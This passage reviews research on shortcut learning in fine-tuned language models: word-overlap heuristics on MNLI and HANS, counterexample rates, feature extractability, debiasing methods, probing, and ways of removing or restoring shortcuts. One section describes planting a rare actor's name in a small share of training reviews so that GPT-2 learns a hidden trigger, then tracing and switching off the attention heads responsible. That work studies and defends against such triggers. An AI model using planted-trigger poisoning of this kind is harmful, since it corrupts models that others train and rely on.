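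### Removing the counterexamples

Tu and colleagues fine-tuned each model for up to 20 epochs with five random seeds, and kept the checkpoint that did best on ordinary validation data. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Model | MNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller, without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT, smaller | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT, larger | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
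| RoBERTa, smaller | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa, larger | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

Pretraining clearly improved accuracy on HANS. To find out why, the researchers ranked MNLI's non-entailment pairs by the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise, then removed increasing numbers of pairs, starting with those that had the most overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell for every model. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training set, most of the pretrained models were close to 50%, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not change accuracy on HANS. The larger RoBERTa held up slightly better than the others.

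This is strong evidence that pretraining alone doesn't lead these models to the linguistic rule on MNLI. The 727 pairs may not be enough by themselves, though, because 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs. Most of those have only partial overlap, but they still contradict a looser version of the heuristic, in which more shared words make entailment more likely.

An experiment on paraphrases better isolates the effect of strict counterexamples. Tu and colleagues trained the smaller BERT on Quora together with several inference datasets, which raised its accuracy on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9%. Accuracy fell to 38.2% when they removed 228 non-paraphrase pairs with complete overlap from Quora, but only to 44.3% when they removed 228 random pairs. So 0.06% of the Quora data accounted for most of the benefit of the extra training. The counterexamples in MNLI, one of the extra datasets, mattered much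 less, since removing all 727 made little more difference than removing random pairs.

The results for the three HANS heuristics fit the same explanation. About 85% of the 727 pairs contradict only the general overlap heuristic, which leaves around 110 for the subsequence and constituent heuristics. The smaller BERT averaged 75.8% on the overlap part of HANS, 59.1% on the constituent part and 52.7% on the subsequence part. Its overlap score is also much higher than the 53% that Bandel and colleagues reported for the same size of BERT after six epochs. So with enough training, even the smaller BERT can drop the shortcut and learn part of the rule.

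### Why the counterexamples take longer

Tu and colleagues also tracked the loss on non-entailment pairs with at least 80% overlap. The average loss over all training pairs fell quickly, but the loss on these pairs took more than 15 epochs to get close to zero. On held-out MNLI data, accuracy on the high-overlap pairs levelled off around epoch 10, while overall accuracy stopped improving around epoch 5.

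In the smaller BERT, accuracy on MNLI was nearly flat from about epoch 3, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about epoch 10. The two-feature example follows the same order. The rise in accuracy on pairs BERT had never seen also suggests that it was doing more than memorising the exceptions.

### Why paraphrases improve less

Quora has about a third as many strict counterexamples as MNLI, but Tu and colleagues think the bigger problem is that models learn less from each one. To test this, they fine-tuned models directly on the challenge data, using up to 11,990 examples from PAWS or from HANS. Every model quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS, but accuracy on PAWS rose slowly, and the models struggled to reach 90% even with all the examples.

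PAWS sentences are longer than HANS sentences (20.7 words on average, against 9.2) and have deeper parse trees (a height of 11.4, against 7.5). Accuracy on PAWS fell as sentences became longer and their parse trees deeper. In a typical pair, the model must decide whether "What's classy if you're poor, but trashy if you're rich?" means the same as the question with "poor" and "rich" swapped.

The learning curves probably exaggerate the difference, because a model trained on HANS can score 100% by memorising the label for each template. A model can't learn the counterexamples in MNLI this way, since they are ordinary sentences. The effect of sentence length is better evidence because it appears within a single dataset, PAWS.

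### Extractability and the evidence a model needs

If some counterexamples teach more than others, it would be useful to know in advance how many a model needs. Lovering and colleagues argue that this depends on how easily the model can extract the two competing features. They call the feature that always determines the label the target feature, $t$, and the shortcut the spurious feature, $s$. Each is either present or absent, which gives four kinds of example:

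| | Spurious feature present | Spurious feature absent |
|---|---|---|
| Target feature present (label 1) | Both | Target-only |
| Target feature absent (label 0) | Spurious-only | Neither |

The spurious-only examples are the counterexamples, and their share of the training set $D$ is the spurious-only rate:

$$\text{spurious-only rate} = \frac{|D_{s\text{-only}}|}{|D|}$$

If the spurious feature is complete word overlap and label 1 is entailment, MNLI's rate is 0.07% by McCoy and colleagues' count. Lovering and colleagues measure extractability by description length (MDL), where a shorter length means an easier feature, and compare the two features by a ratio:

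$$\text{relative extractability} = \frac{\mathrm{MDL}(s)}{\mathrm{MDL}(t)}$$

A ratio of 1 means that both features are equally easy to extract, and a ratio far below 1 means that the shortcut is much easier. The hypothesis is that the lower the ratio, the higher the spurious-only rate must be before the model uses the target feature.

They first tested this on a small network without pretraining. Its inputs were sequences of ten numbers, and the shortcut was always the presence of the number 2. They varied the target rule:

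| Target rule | Shortened example | MDL of the target (thousand bits) | Relative extractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the number 1 | 2 4 11 1 4 | 0.29 | About 1.25 |
| Begins with a repeated number | 5 5 11 12 2 | 176 | 0.002 |
| Has two equal neighbours anywhere | 11 12 3 3 2 | 242 | 0.0015 |
| First number equals last number | 7 2 11 12 7 | 398 | 0.0009 |

With the first rule, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training data were spurious-only examples. With the last rule, it failed to learn that the target feature alone determines the label, even when these counterexamples made up a large part of the data. The last rule's description length, which measures how hard it is to learn, is about twice the 200,000 bits needed to send the 200,000 labels without any prediction. It is this long because classifiers trained on the first small blocks of data overfitted and made confident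 mistakes, which lengthened the message.

### Twenty grammatical tasks

Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained models to judge whether sentences are grammatical. The target features involved subject-verb agreement, the use of words like "ever" that usually need a negative context ("no girl ever played", but not "a girl ever played"), and the gap left after a question word, as in "I know what you recognized". The shortcuts included sentence length, tense and the presence of particular words.

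In one task, every grammatical training sentence has a singular noun just before the verb, as in "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman." A model could call a sentence grammatical whenever it finds such a noun. Counterexamples like "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" also have the singular noun, but the verb doesn't agree with its subject.

The 20 tasks each had about 2,000 training sentences and spurious-only rates from 0% to 50%. The researchers found the lowest rate at which a model's F1 score exceeded 0.99 on each task, and compared that rate with relative extractability. A negative correlation means that a target feature that is relatively easier to extract needs fewer counterexamples.

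| Model | Correlation with relative extractability | With the target's MDL alone | With the shortcut's MDL alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | -0.82 | 0.44 | -0.71 |
| RoBERTa | -0.74 | 0.14 | -0.73 |
| T5 | -0.67 | 0.48 | -0.27 |
| GPT-2 | -0.50 | -0.08 | -0.45 |

When the target feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, models used it even without counterexamples. So a model can switch to the linguistic rule without them, but only if pretraining has made that rule at least as easy to extract as the shortcut. This probably also explains why RoBERTa-base often used the linguistic rule in Warstadt and colleagues' ambiguous tasks but relied on word overlap, which is very easy to extract, on MNLI.

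One weakness of the correlations is that the predictor resembles the outcome. The researchers didn't freeze the model when they measured description length, so the measure reflects how quickly the whole network learns a feature during fine-tuning. For the target feature, they measured how quickly the network learns to separate spurious-only examples from examples with both features, which is the distinction a model has to make to overcome the shortcut.

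This can't be the whole explanation, because the target's description length alone predicted little. For RoBERTa, the shortcut's description length alone predicted almost as well as the ratio did. In these tasks, the ease of the shortcut mattered more than the difficulty of the grammar. Lovering and colleagues also say they have not shown that extractability is the cause. Showing this would require making a feature easier to extract, perhaps by training on an intermediate task, and then checking whether the model needs fewer counterexamples.

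### Replacing one shortcut with another

A few counterexamples helped less in an earlier experiment by three of the same researchers. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, used the same kind of number sequences but added both spurious-only and target-only examples. Adding spurious-only examples improved the network's accuracy on spurious-only test cases, but had no significant effect on its accuracy when the target feature appeared without the shortcut. The network stopped relying on the number 2 alone to predict label 1, but still did not fully rely on the target rule.

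Adding a few target-only examples could also lower accuracy on other cases. When these examples made up less than about 1% of the data, accuracy on target-only cases rose, but accuracy on sequences with neither feature stayed flat or fell. A simple explanation for both changes is that the network switched from predicting label 0 to predicting label 1 for sequences without a 2, while still using only the number 2 to decide. Above about 1%, all the accuracies rose together, which requires some use of the target feature.

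The network was small and had no pretraining. MNLI is also more favourable in one respect, because fewer than 2% of its entailment pairs have complete overlap and the rest show entailment without the strict form of the shortcut. The experiment still offers a plausible explanation for models that lose the overlap heuristic and end up guessing.

### Reinforcement learning and reading comprehension

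The pattern extends beyond labelled data. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, fine-tuned GPT-2 with rewards from a second model. GPT-2 had to continue film reviews in a positive tone if the prompt had the target feature and in a negative tone otherwise. In one task, the target feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the shortcut was the word "review" in front of the rating.

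The researchers ordered the tasks by relative extractability. With the most extractable target features, GPT-2 earned high rewards on spurious-only prompts without any counterexamples. The three harder tasks needed counterexample rates of 1%, 5% and 50%. Results on target-only prompts, which never appeared in training, were mixed. In the hardest task, a high rate of counterexamples also hurt performance, and GPT-2 apparently learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. The researchers left out runs that failed on prompts with neither feature, so the results describe only runs in which training broadly worked.

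In reading comprehension, the share of counterexamples needed also depends on the shortcut. Lai and colleagues found that, as expected, the F1 score of BiDAF, an older reading model, on the hard questions fell from 69% to 55% as the share of shortcut questions in training rose from 0% to 90%. But Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, found that BERT needed a smaller share of counterexamples to overcome the shortcuts it learned most readily. On SQuAD, the easiest shortcut was to look for the answer in the first sentence. BERT did equally well on questions where this shortcut worked and questions where it didn't when 70% of the training questions contradicted it. On multiple-choice questions, closing that gap took 80% for a shortcut based on a telltale word in the answer options and 90% for one based on word overlap.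 For two SQuAD shortcuts that were harder to learn, almost no share of counterexamples closed the gap.

Lovering and colleagues' hypothesis predicts the opposite, since an easier shortcut should take more evidence to overcome. But they looked for near-perfect accuracy on counterexamples, while Shinoda and colleagues looked for equal scores on two groups of natural questions, which can differ in difficulty for other reasons. An answer outside the first sentence doesn't necessarily make a question hard, but an answer outside the sentence most similar to the question probably does, so BERT could do worse on those questions without using any shortcut. With only three shares to compare, from two datasets, this is weak evidence against the extractability account.

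### A compression account of when the switch happens

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn a similar idea into a formula. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. A learner pays once to describe its rule and then pays again for every label the rule fails to predict with certainty. For a rule $p$ and $N$ training examples, the expected cost is

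$$J(p) = L(p) + N\cdot D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label compared with the best possible predictor. A shortcut has a small $L$ and a larger $D$. A more complex rule that is always right has a large $L$ and a $D$ of zero. With little data the shortcut is cheaper overall, and the complex rule becomes cheaper when $N$ passes

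$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{rule}} - L_{\text{shortcut}}}{D_{\text{shortcut}} - D_{\text{rule}}}$$

Suppose the shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and the linguistic rule takes 5,000. If the shortcut is right 90% of the time, the best predictor based on it costs 0.469 bits per label, so

$$N^* = \frac{5{,}000 - 100}{0.469} \approx 10{,}400$$

If the shortcut is right 99.9% of the time, encoding its exceptions takes only 0.0114 bits per label, so the switch requires about 430,000 examples. The number of counterexamples at the switch changes much less, falling from about 1,040 in the 90% case to 430, because each exception takes more bits to encode when exceptions are rarer. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps by shortening the descriptions of complex rules. If it cut the linguistic rule's description to 1,000 bits, the switch in the 90% case would come at about 1,900 examples.

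The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how little a model gains from learning grammar on MNLI. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,419 pairs with complete overlap. Encoding the labels of these pairs from overlap alone takes about 0.49 bits per pair, or 1,200 bits in total, so the linguistic rule is worth learning for them only if it adds less than 1,200 bits to what the pretrained model already encodes. Pairs with partial overlap would raise that limit. In the few-shot experiments of Utama and colleagues, whose samples should contain about one exception, the rule would have to add almost no bits.

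Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to classify each digit as above or below 5. The digit's colour was a simple but unreliable cue. They estimated each rule's description length by training networks on one feature at a time, then predicted how much data a network would need before it switched from colour to shape. In other tests, the images also had watermarks, a complex cue that was highly predictive in training. As the theory predicts, networks switched from the digit's shape to the watermarks when given enough data. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across all the settings.

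These networks started from random weights, so the theory still needs to be tested on fine-tuned language models. It also assumes that a learner uses one feature at a time, but the trained networks shifted gradually from one feature to another. $N$ is the number of distinct examples, not passes over them, so the formula describes which rule a learner should end up with but does not explain why BERT needs ten epochs to get there.

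### Adding counterexamples on purpose

If a model relies on a shortcut because it has seen too few counterexamples, adding some should help. Min and colleagues created new MNLI pairs by swapping subjects and objects. From "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", for example, they made the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labelled the pair as non-entailment. They fine-tuned the smaller BERT with 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs added to the training data.

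| HANS pairs that break the overlap heuristic | Without added pairs | With 1,215 added pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All overlap pairs | 28% | 73% |
| Subject and object swapped | 19% | 100% |
| Noun inside a prepositional phrase | 41% | 89% |
| Relative clause | 33% | 83% |
| Passive | 1% | 13% |

Adding 101 pairs raised BERT's accuracy on swapped pairs to only 53%, but 405 were enough for it to get every one right. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. Accuracy fell on the overlap pairs that fit the heuristic, but the best model did about equally well on those and on the pairs that contradict it, and scored well above chance.

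The improvement on relative clauses and prepositional phrases is the most important result, because none of the added pairs were designed to teach those constructions. BERT must have connected the task to something more general than the swap. But passives barely improved, and the subsequence pairs improved much less than the overlap pairs. Adding pairs with randomly shuffled words and random labels had no effect.

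The 405 added pairs are not many more than the 261 exceptions McCoy and colleagues found in MNLI. But a negation in the premise can explain about half of those exceptions, while no similarly easy rule explains the added pairs. So the number of counterexamples doesn't predict their effect well unless we also know which other rules would explain them.

Min and colleagues had to know the shortcut in order to write their pairs. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, looked for counterexamples without that knowledge. They call a training example forgettable if a model classifies it correctly at one point and wrongly later, or never gets it right. For five epochs, they trained a simple model that ignores word order, and they found 63,390 forgettable examples in MNLI, about 16% of the data. Entailment pairs share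 more words than other pairs in MNLI as a whole, but fewer among the forgettable examples.

The researchers fine-tuned BERT on all of MNLI for three epochs, then on the forgettable examples alone for three more at a lower learning rate. Accuracy on HANS rose from 62.9% to 70.5%, and accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.4% to 83.1%. When the second round used the same number of random examples instead, accuracy on HANS reached only 63.6%. Fine-tuning on forgettable examples also raised accuracy on PAWS from 34.5% to 48.8%, which is still below the 72% a model would get by never answering "paraphrase".

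Some of the gain on HANS may come from BERT answering "entailment" less readily. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found that BERT could already separate many entailments from non-entailments on HANS before the second round, but only with a very high threshold for answering "entailment". Afterwards the best threshold was the usual 0.5. The shortcut is reversed in the forgettable examples, so training on them would make BERT less ready to answer "entailment" even if it learned no new grammar. The method did not improve results on several other difficult test sets.

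The hard examples cannot replace the rest of the data. When the researchers used BERT to find forgettable examples and trained a new BERT on those alone, it scored 49.6% on MNLI, compared with 74.7% for one trained on a random sample of the same size.

*Stable but Wrong* (2026) tested counterexamples on an image classifier that had already learned a shortcut. Adding a small patch to a picture initially changed the classifier's prediction 33.5% of the time. An update with 50 relevant counterexamples lowered this rate to about 10%. That reduction was 14.6 percentage points larger than the one from a matched set of images without the patch, so the improvement didn't come only from extra training. The 50 counterexamples didn't remove the effect completely, since the patch changed the prediction of a classifier that had never learned the shortcut only 1.2% of the time.

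The nearest recent work on larger next-word models concerns mathematics. In *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 70 million parameters on 262,000 maths problems for a third of an epoch. They grouped the problems by how their loss changed during this training, then added copies of the harder group, about 38% of the data. Fine-tuning on this mixture improved accuracy in four models with 0.6 to 2.7 billion parameters, by up to 18% in relative terms. Adding copies of random problems made little difference, and adding copies of easy ones lowered accuracy.

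Gangavarapu and colleagues did not measure reliance on any particular shortcut. A model can learn a problem late because the problem contradicts an easy cue or because it requires more steps. Their results support giving late-learned examples more weight, but do not show whether the benefit comes from counterexamples.

### When to stop fine-tuning

A researcher who stops fine-tuning BERT on MNLI when ordinary validation accuracy levels off, around epoch 3, will stop before the counterexamples have had most of their effect. A rise in validation loss can be an equally misleading signal to stop, because Tu and colleagues saw that loss increase while accuracy stayed almost the same.

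The later improvement can't be seen in ordinary validation data because they contain so few counterexamples. MNLI's main validation set has 9,815 pairs. If strict counterexamples are as common there as in the training set, it contains about 18. A model that gets all of them right would score only 0.18 percentage points higher than one that gets them all wrong. By comparison, scores varied by 1.2 points across McCoy, Min and Linzen's 100 BERT runs, which differed only in random seed.

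Tu and colleagues conclude that researchers need other criteria for choosing a checkpoint. Researchers could set aside more of the high-overlap training pairs and track accuracy on them separately. That set should include entailment pairs too, because otherwise they could end up choosing a model that has only begun to answer "non-entailment" more often. They would also need to know the shortcut, although they could use forgettable examples to help find it.

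## Whether a dropped shortcut is erased or only unused

A model that has stopped following the overlap rule on challenge pairs could be in any of three states. Fine-tuning may have erased the cue, so the model's vectors no longer distinguish pairs with complete overlap from other pairs. The vectors may still carry that information, but the final classifier does not use it. Or the classifier may still respond to the cue, but too weakly to change the answer, in which case slightly strengthening that response would bring the old errors back.

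The difference between an erased shortcut and an unused one matters to anyone who trains the model further or reuses its vectors for another task. A model would have to relearn an erased cue, but it could return to an unused one by changing a few weights. Erasure is never complete, because the words are still in the input and a network could always compute their overlap again. The practical question is therefore how easily a classifier can read the cue from the vectors it receives.

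### Debiasing that makes the cue easier to read

Most of the direct evidence comes from debiasing, training methods designed to stop a model from relying on a shortcut. Mendelson and Belinkov compared debiased BERT models with ordinary ones. Every method they tested pairs the main model with a weak model that learns little besides the shortcut. The weak model may be one that receives only hand-picked features, such as whether all the hypothesis words appear in the premise, a BERT trained on about 2,000 examples, or a TinyBERT with only 4.4 million parameters.

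The methods use the weak model's predictions in different ways. Debiased focal loss gives less weight to examples that the weak model gets right:

$$L = -(1-p_b)^{\gamma}\log p_m$$

Here $p_b$ and $p_m$ are the probabilities that the weak and main models assign to the correct label. With $\gamma = 2$, an example has a weight of 0.01 if $p_b = 0.9$ and 0.81 if $p_b = 0.1$, so the counterexample counts 81 times as much.

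Product of experts multiplies the main model's probabilities by the weak model's during training and uses the main model alone afterwards. Confidence regularisation takes the predictions of an ordinary fine-tuned model, makes them less confident where the weak model is confident, and trains a new model to match them.

Mendelson and Belinkov then applied their linear probes for complete overlap, unbroken subsequences and negative words. These are some of their MNLI results, averaged over five runs. The HANS columns give accuracy on pairs where the heuristic fails.

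| BERT model | Overlap: compression | Overlap: probe accuracy | HANS overlap pairs | Subsequence: compression | HANS subsequence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | 59.7% | | 1.4 | |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | 77.4% | | 1.9 | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Product of experts, TinyBERT | 3.6 | 90.9% | 63.5% | 3.9 | 13.2% |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 92.3% | 53.2% | 4.3 | 18.4% |
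| Focal loss, TinyBERT trained first | 4.8 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 4.6 | 45.9% |
| Focal loss, both models trained together | 4.9 | 93.0% | 74.0% | 4.7 | 57.6% |

All eight debiased models in the full comparison did better than ordinary BERT on these HANS pairs, and the cue was easier to extract from all of them. A rise in compression from 3.2 to 4.9 means the probe needs about 35% fewer bits to transmit which pairs overlap. Strengthening the debiasing alone, by increasing $\gamma$ from 1 to 4, also raised compression.

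Mendelson and Belinkov found the same trends when they split the probing data by label. They checked this because most pairs with complete overlap are entailments, so the probe could do well by detecting the label BERT was about to predict.

The results were less uniform elsewhere. On SNLI, an older inference dataset, two of the debiased models had lower compression for overlap than ordinary BERT (4.2 and 4.1, against 4.6) but did better on HANS. For negative words in MNLI, debiasing raised compression from 2.42 to between 2.60 and 2.85, but some of the debiased models did no better on the hard test examples. On FEVER, where the task is to decide whether evidence supports a claim, compression for negative words rose only from 2.97 to between 3.00 and 3.31.

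Mendelson and Belinkov also claim that the better a debiasing method works, the more accessible it makes the cue. They report seven correlations between robustness and compression, ranging from -0.26 to 0.76. Each comes from only six to eight models, and none is significant at the 5% level. They have much stronger evidence that debiasing usually leaves the cue easier to read than ordinary fine-tuning does.

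### Why debiasing might have this effect

None of these losses penalises a network for representing the cue, and product of experts can even reward it for doing so. If training fits the combined prediction to the true label probabilities $p(y \mid x)$, the best main model satisfies

$$p_m(y \mid x) \propto \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_b(y \mid x)}$$

The main model has to divide out the weak model's prediction. Suppose 89% of pairs with complete overlap are entailments, and the main model can't parse one of these pairs. The weak model gives entailment a probability of 0.89, so the main model should give entailment and non-entailment equal probabilities. To do this for that pair but not for others, it has to detect the overlap. The incentive to detect overlap is strongest for difficult pairs, because the division makes no difference when the main model is certain of the answer.

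Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022) give a similar explanation in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*. They argue that these methods change how likely each label is when the cue is present but do not remove the cue from the vectors.

Mendelson and Belinkov found little sign that debiased models encode more grammar, which could also have explained why they do better. They probed for nine linguistic properties, including the tense of the main verb and whether two neighbouring words had swapped places. Ordinary fine-tuning made most of these properties harder to extract. Compression for swapped words, for example, fell from 2.41 to 1.61, and the debiased models averaged 1.67. The probes read only one vector per sentence, so they could miss information held elsewhere in the network.

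### A method that makes the cue harder to read

Lyu and colleagues tried to remove the cue from the vectors themselves. Their method, debiasing contrastive learning, adds a loss that pulls together the vectors of examples that have the same label but differ in the cue. The loss also pushes apart the vectors of examples that have different labels but that a weak model treats as similar.

For the first group, they select training examples where TinyBERT assigns a probability of at least 0.6 to a wrong label. On MNLI, these should include many pairs where overlap is misleading. In each epoch, they reselect the examples to push apart, because the weak model's vectors change as it trains.

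| BERT model | MNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy | Overlap: compression | Overlap: probe accuracy | Negative words: compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.2% | 61.2% | 3.29 | 88.8% | 2.44 |
| Product of experts | 81.6% | 67.3% | 3.68 | 92.4% | 2.47 |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.2% | 64.9% | 4.34 | 93.3% | 2.70 |
| Contrastive method | 84.2% | 68.3% | 2.79 | 85.4% | 1.88 |

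Product of experts and the contrastive method improved HANS accuracy by similar amounts but moved compression in opposite directions. So a model can rely less on the overlap cue whether that cue becomes easier or harder to read.

The contrastive method is still far from erasing the cue, since the probe detects overlap 85% of the time. Mendelson and Belinkov measured a compression of 1.9 in BERT before fine-tuning and 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning, which is close to Lyu and colleagues' 3.29. If the two studies are comparable, the contrastive method reversed only about a third of the increase that fine-tuning causes.

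### The intended feature in models that follow a shortcut

A model that follows a shortcut may still encode the intended feature in its vectors, even if its classifier doesn't use it. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues test this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022). They fine-tune a network in the ordinary way, then keep all its weights fixed except the last layer, which they replace with a new one trained on held-out data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

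Two of their six datasets are text. In MNLI, the cue is a negation word in the hypothesis, which often accompanies contradiction. The three labels, with and without negation, make six groups, and only 1,521 of about 206,000 training pairs are entailments with a negation word. In CivilComments, the task is to identify toxic comments, and the cue is any mention of a gender, sexuality, race or religion. The researchers report each model's accuracy on the group where it does worst.

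| BERT training | MNLI, worst group | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.5% | 61.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, new last layer | 72.6% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 73.5% | 80.4% |
| Group DRO, new last layer | 73.3% | 77.3% |

Group DRO is a training method that minimises the loss on the worst group. In runs that stopped early, retraining the last layer of an ordinary model recovered most of Group DRO's advantage, 5.1 of 6.0 points on MNLI and 17.8 of 19.4 on CivilComments. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that methods like Group DRO mainly improve how the last layer weighs existing features.

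A new last layer is a kind of probe and has the usual limits of one, but it also produces a working classifier and needs little training data. The smallest MNLI group in the held-out set has 613 pairs, so a balanced sample has at most 613 pairs from each group.

Both the intended feature and the negation shortcut became easier to read from BERT's vectors during fine-tuning. With a new last layer trained on the labels, BERT's worst-group accuracy on MNLI rose from 37.4% before fine-tuning to 73.8% after five epochs. With a last layer trained to detect negation instead, it rose from 69.9% to 83.6%. After the same fine-tuning, a BERT without pretraining reached only 45.4% on the labels but 94.9% on negation. Pretraining seems to help the vectors represent the intended feature, but even a network that has learned little about inference can represent a single word associated with a label.

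During ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy with a new last layer came close to its final level within five epochs and then stayed roughly constant, even on datasets where the model's own worst-group accuracy fell. So later training can change which features the classifier uses without erasing the intended one.

Word overlap may be different, because the rule that should replace it depends on syntax. In Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux's study, the probe scored 72% on HANS while BERT's own answers were near chance, which suggests that the vectors contain some information BERT doesn't use. But Bhaskar and colleagues found that as BERT's accuracy on the challenge pairs rose, it needed a larger part of the network to handle them, which a change confined to the last layer would not explain.

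### Attention heads that act on an actor's name

Probes can't show which parts of a network turn a cue into an answer. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) traced that process in GPT-2 using a planted cue. They fine-tuned the model to judge whether two-sentence extracts from film reviews were positive or negative. In about 0.3% of the training reviews, they replaced an actor's name with one that appeared only in positive reviews or only in negative ones.

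At test time, the name associated with negative reviews lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%. The name associated with positive reviews lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 70% to 33%. When planted names appeared in 1% of the training data, the model misclassified almost every review that contained the misleading name.

To find the components responsible, Eshuijs and colleagues ran each review twice, once with the planted name and once with a random name of the same length. They copied one component's output at a time from one run into the other and measured the change in the label scores. A few attention heads in the last layers had the largest direct effect. These heads attend to the name and add a vector that favours one label, using information about the name from the network's first feed-forward layer.

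GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its vector at the name's position contains no information about later words. The heads can therefore push the model towards "negative" based on the name alone. Copying the activity of these components into a run with a random name reproduced more than half of the planted name's effect.

Switching off the heads reduced the average loss of accuracy from 30 points to 6, and changed accuracy on reviews with their original names by less than one point. With the heads off, the name associated with negative reviews lowered accuracy by less than a point, but the other name still lowered it by about 11.

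This intervention leaves the layers below the heads unchanged, so they still represent the name, although the network mostly doesn't use it. Turning the heads back on would restore the shortcut immediately. It is an open question whether further training would produce the same state. Eshuijs and colleagues note that later layers sometimes compensate for missing heads. They also found that rarer planted names involved more components, so a natural cue could be harder to isolate.

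BERT may handle such a cue differently because its vector for a name can draw on words on both sides of the name. Word overlap also has no single position in the text for an attention head to attend to.

### Removing part of the weight change

Another way to look for a shortcut is to examine how fine-tuning changed the weights. In *Shortcuts in the Tail* (Sun and Troitskii, 2026), the researchers subtract each pretrained weight matrix from its fine-tuned version and split the difference into simple components by singular value decomposition:

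$$\Delta W = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{pretrained}} = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each $\sigma_i$ is the size of one component. The method keeps the largest components, discards the rest, and adds the result back to the pretrained weights, without further training.

They tested this on two Qwen models and a Gemma model, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, after fine-tuning on MNLI, Quora, FEVER or CivilComments. They measured shortcut reliance as the difference in accuracy between groups where the shortcut works and groups where it fails. Keeping 5% to 20% of the components reduced that difference by 23% to 68% and lowered accuracy by less than two points. The reductions on MNLI were 41%, 23% and 45% for the three models.

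These figures are probably somewhat too favourable, because Sun and Troitskii appear to have used the same data to choose how many components to keep and to report their results. They also describe a fivefold reduction on CivilComments, but the largest reduction in their table is 68%, or about threefold.

Sun and Troitskii argue that the main components hold what the model learned about the task, while the smaller ones hold much of the shortcut. Keeping random components, or only the smallest, gave worse results, so the order of the components matters. But discarding components also moves the model back towards its pretrained state, before it had learned the shortcut. They acknowledge that they don't know how much of the improvement comes from this, and they have not examined the components directly.

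The proposal also seems to conflict with the evidence that models learn shortcuts early because shortcuts reduce the loss quickly. One might expect learning such a cue to produce some of the largest weight changes. Both ideas could be right if the task itself requires even larger changes, but nobody has tracked these components during fine-tuning to find out.

### When the cue and the label share a direction

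Singh took measurements throughout the fine-tuning of Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. The evidence that a cue does harm when its direction aligns with the label's comes mainly from an experiment that used capital letters as the cue. When 99% of the training reviews had the cue, Llama's accuracy on normal text fell to 49%, from 93% without the cue. In the deeper layers, the cosine between the cue and label directions was roughly 0.26 to 0.28 for Llama and 0.31 to 0.34 for Gemma.

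The cosines for word overlap in MNLI were much lower, roughly between 0.06 and 0.15, and those for the speaker prefixes were in almost the same range during training. The measure therefore separates capital letters from the other cues, but it doesn't clearly separate word overlap from the speaker prefixes, which are supposed to be readable and mostly unused.

Singh also trained models with a penalty on this alignment. Accuracy without the shortcut rose in both models for capital letters and for overlap, but not for speaker prefixes. The reported gain is exactly 10.0 points in all four successful cases, which is very unlikely in separate training runs. The result needs replication before it counts as good evidence that alignment matters.

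### Bringing a shortcut back

A classifier that ignores a readable cue might ignore it at any strength, or might act on it if the signal were stronger. A probe can't distinguish these cases because it replaces the original classifier with a new one. In *Association Restoration Test*, Lu and Ji (2026) keep the original classifier and strengthen the cue. Their experiments use image classifiers, such as one that separates land birds from water birds and can use the background as a shortcut.

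For each class, they find the direction $u$ in the network's final vectors that best separates, on average, images with one background from images with the other. They then change an image's vector $h$ to

$$h' = h + \beta\,u u^{\top}(h-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average vector for that class. With their usual setting of $\beta = 2$, this triples the image's distance from the class average along $u$. If the original classifier starts making shortcut errors again, the shortcut is restorable.

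One study tested seven methods meant to reduce shortcut use on three main datasets. On the bird images, a linear probe could identify the background within each class 85.0% of the time after ordinary training and 84.6% of the time, on average, after these methods. Last-layer retraining couldn't have removed the background information because it doesn't alter the vectors the probe reads. The other methods could have removed it but did not.

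Strengthening the cue had the least effect on networks retrained from scratch on balanced data. Last-layer retraining and Group DRO were often more resistant than four methods adapted from machine unlearning, which tries to remove specific information from a trained model. After those four, strengthening the cue frequently brought back many shortcut errors.

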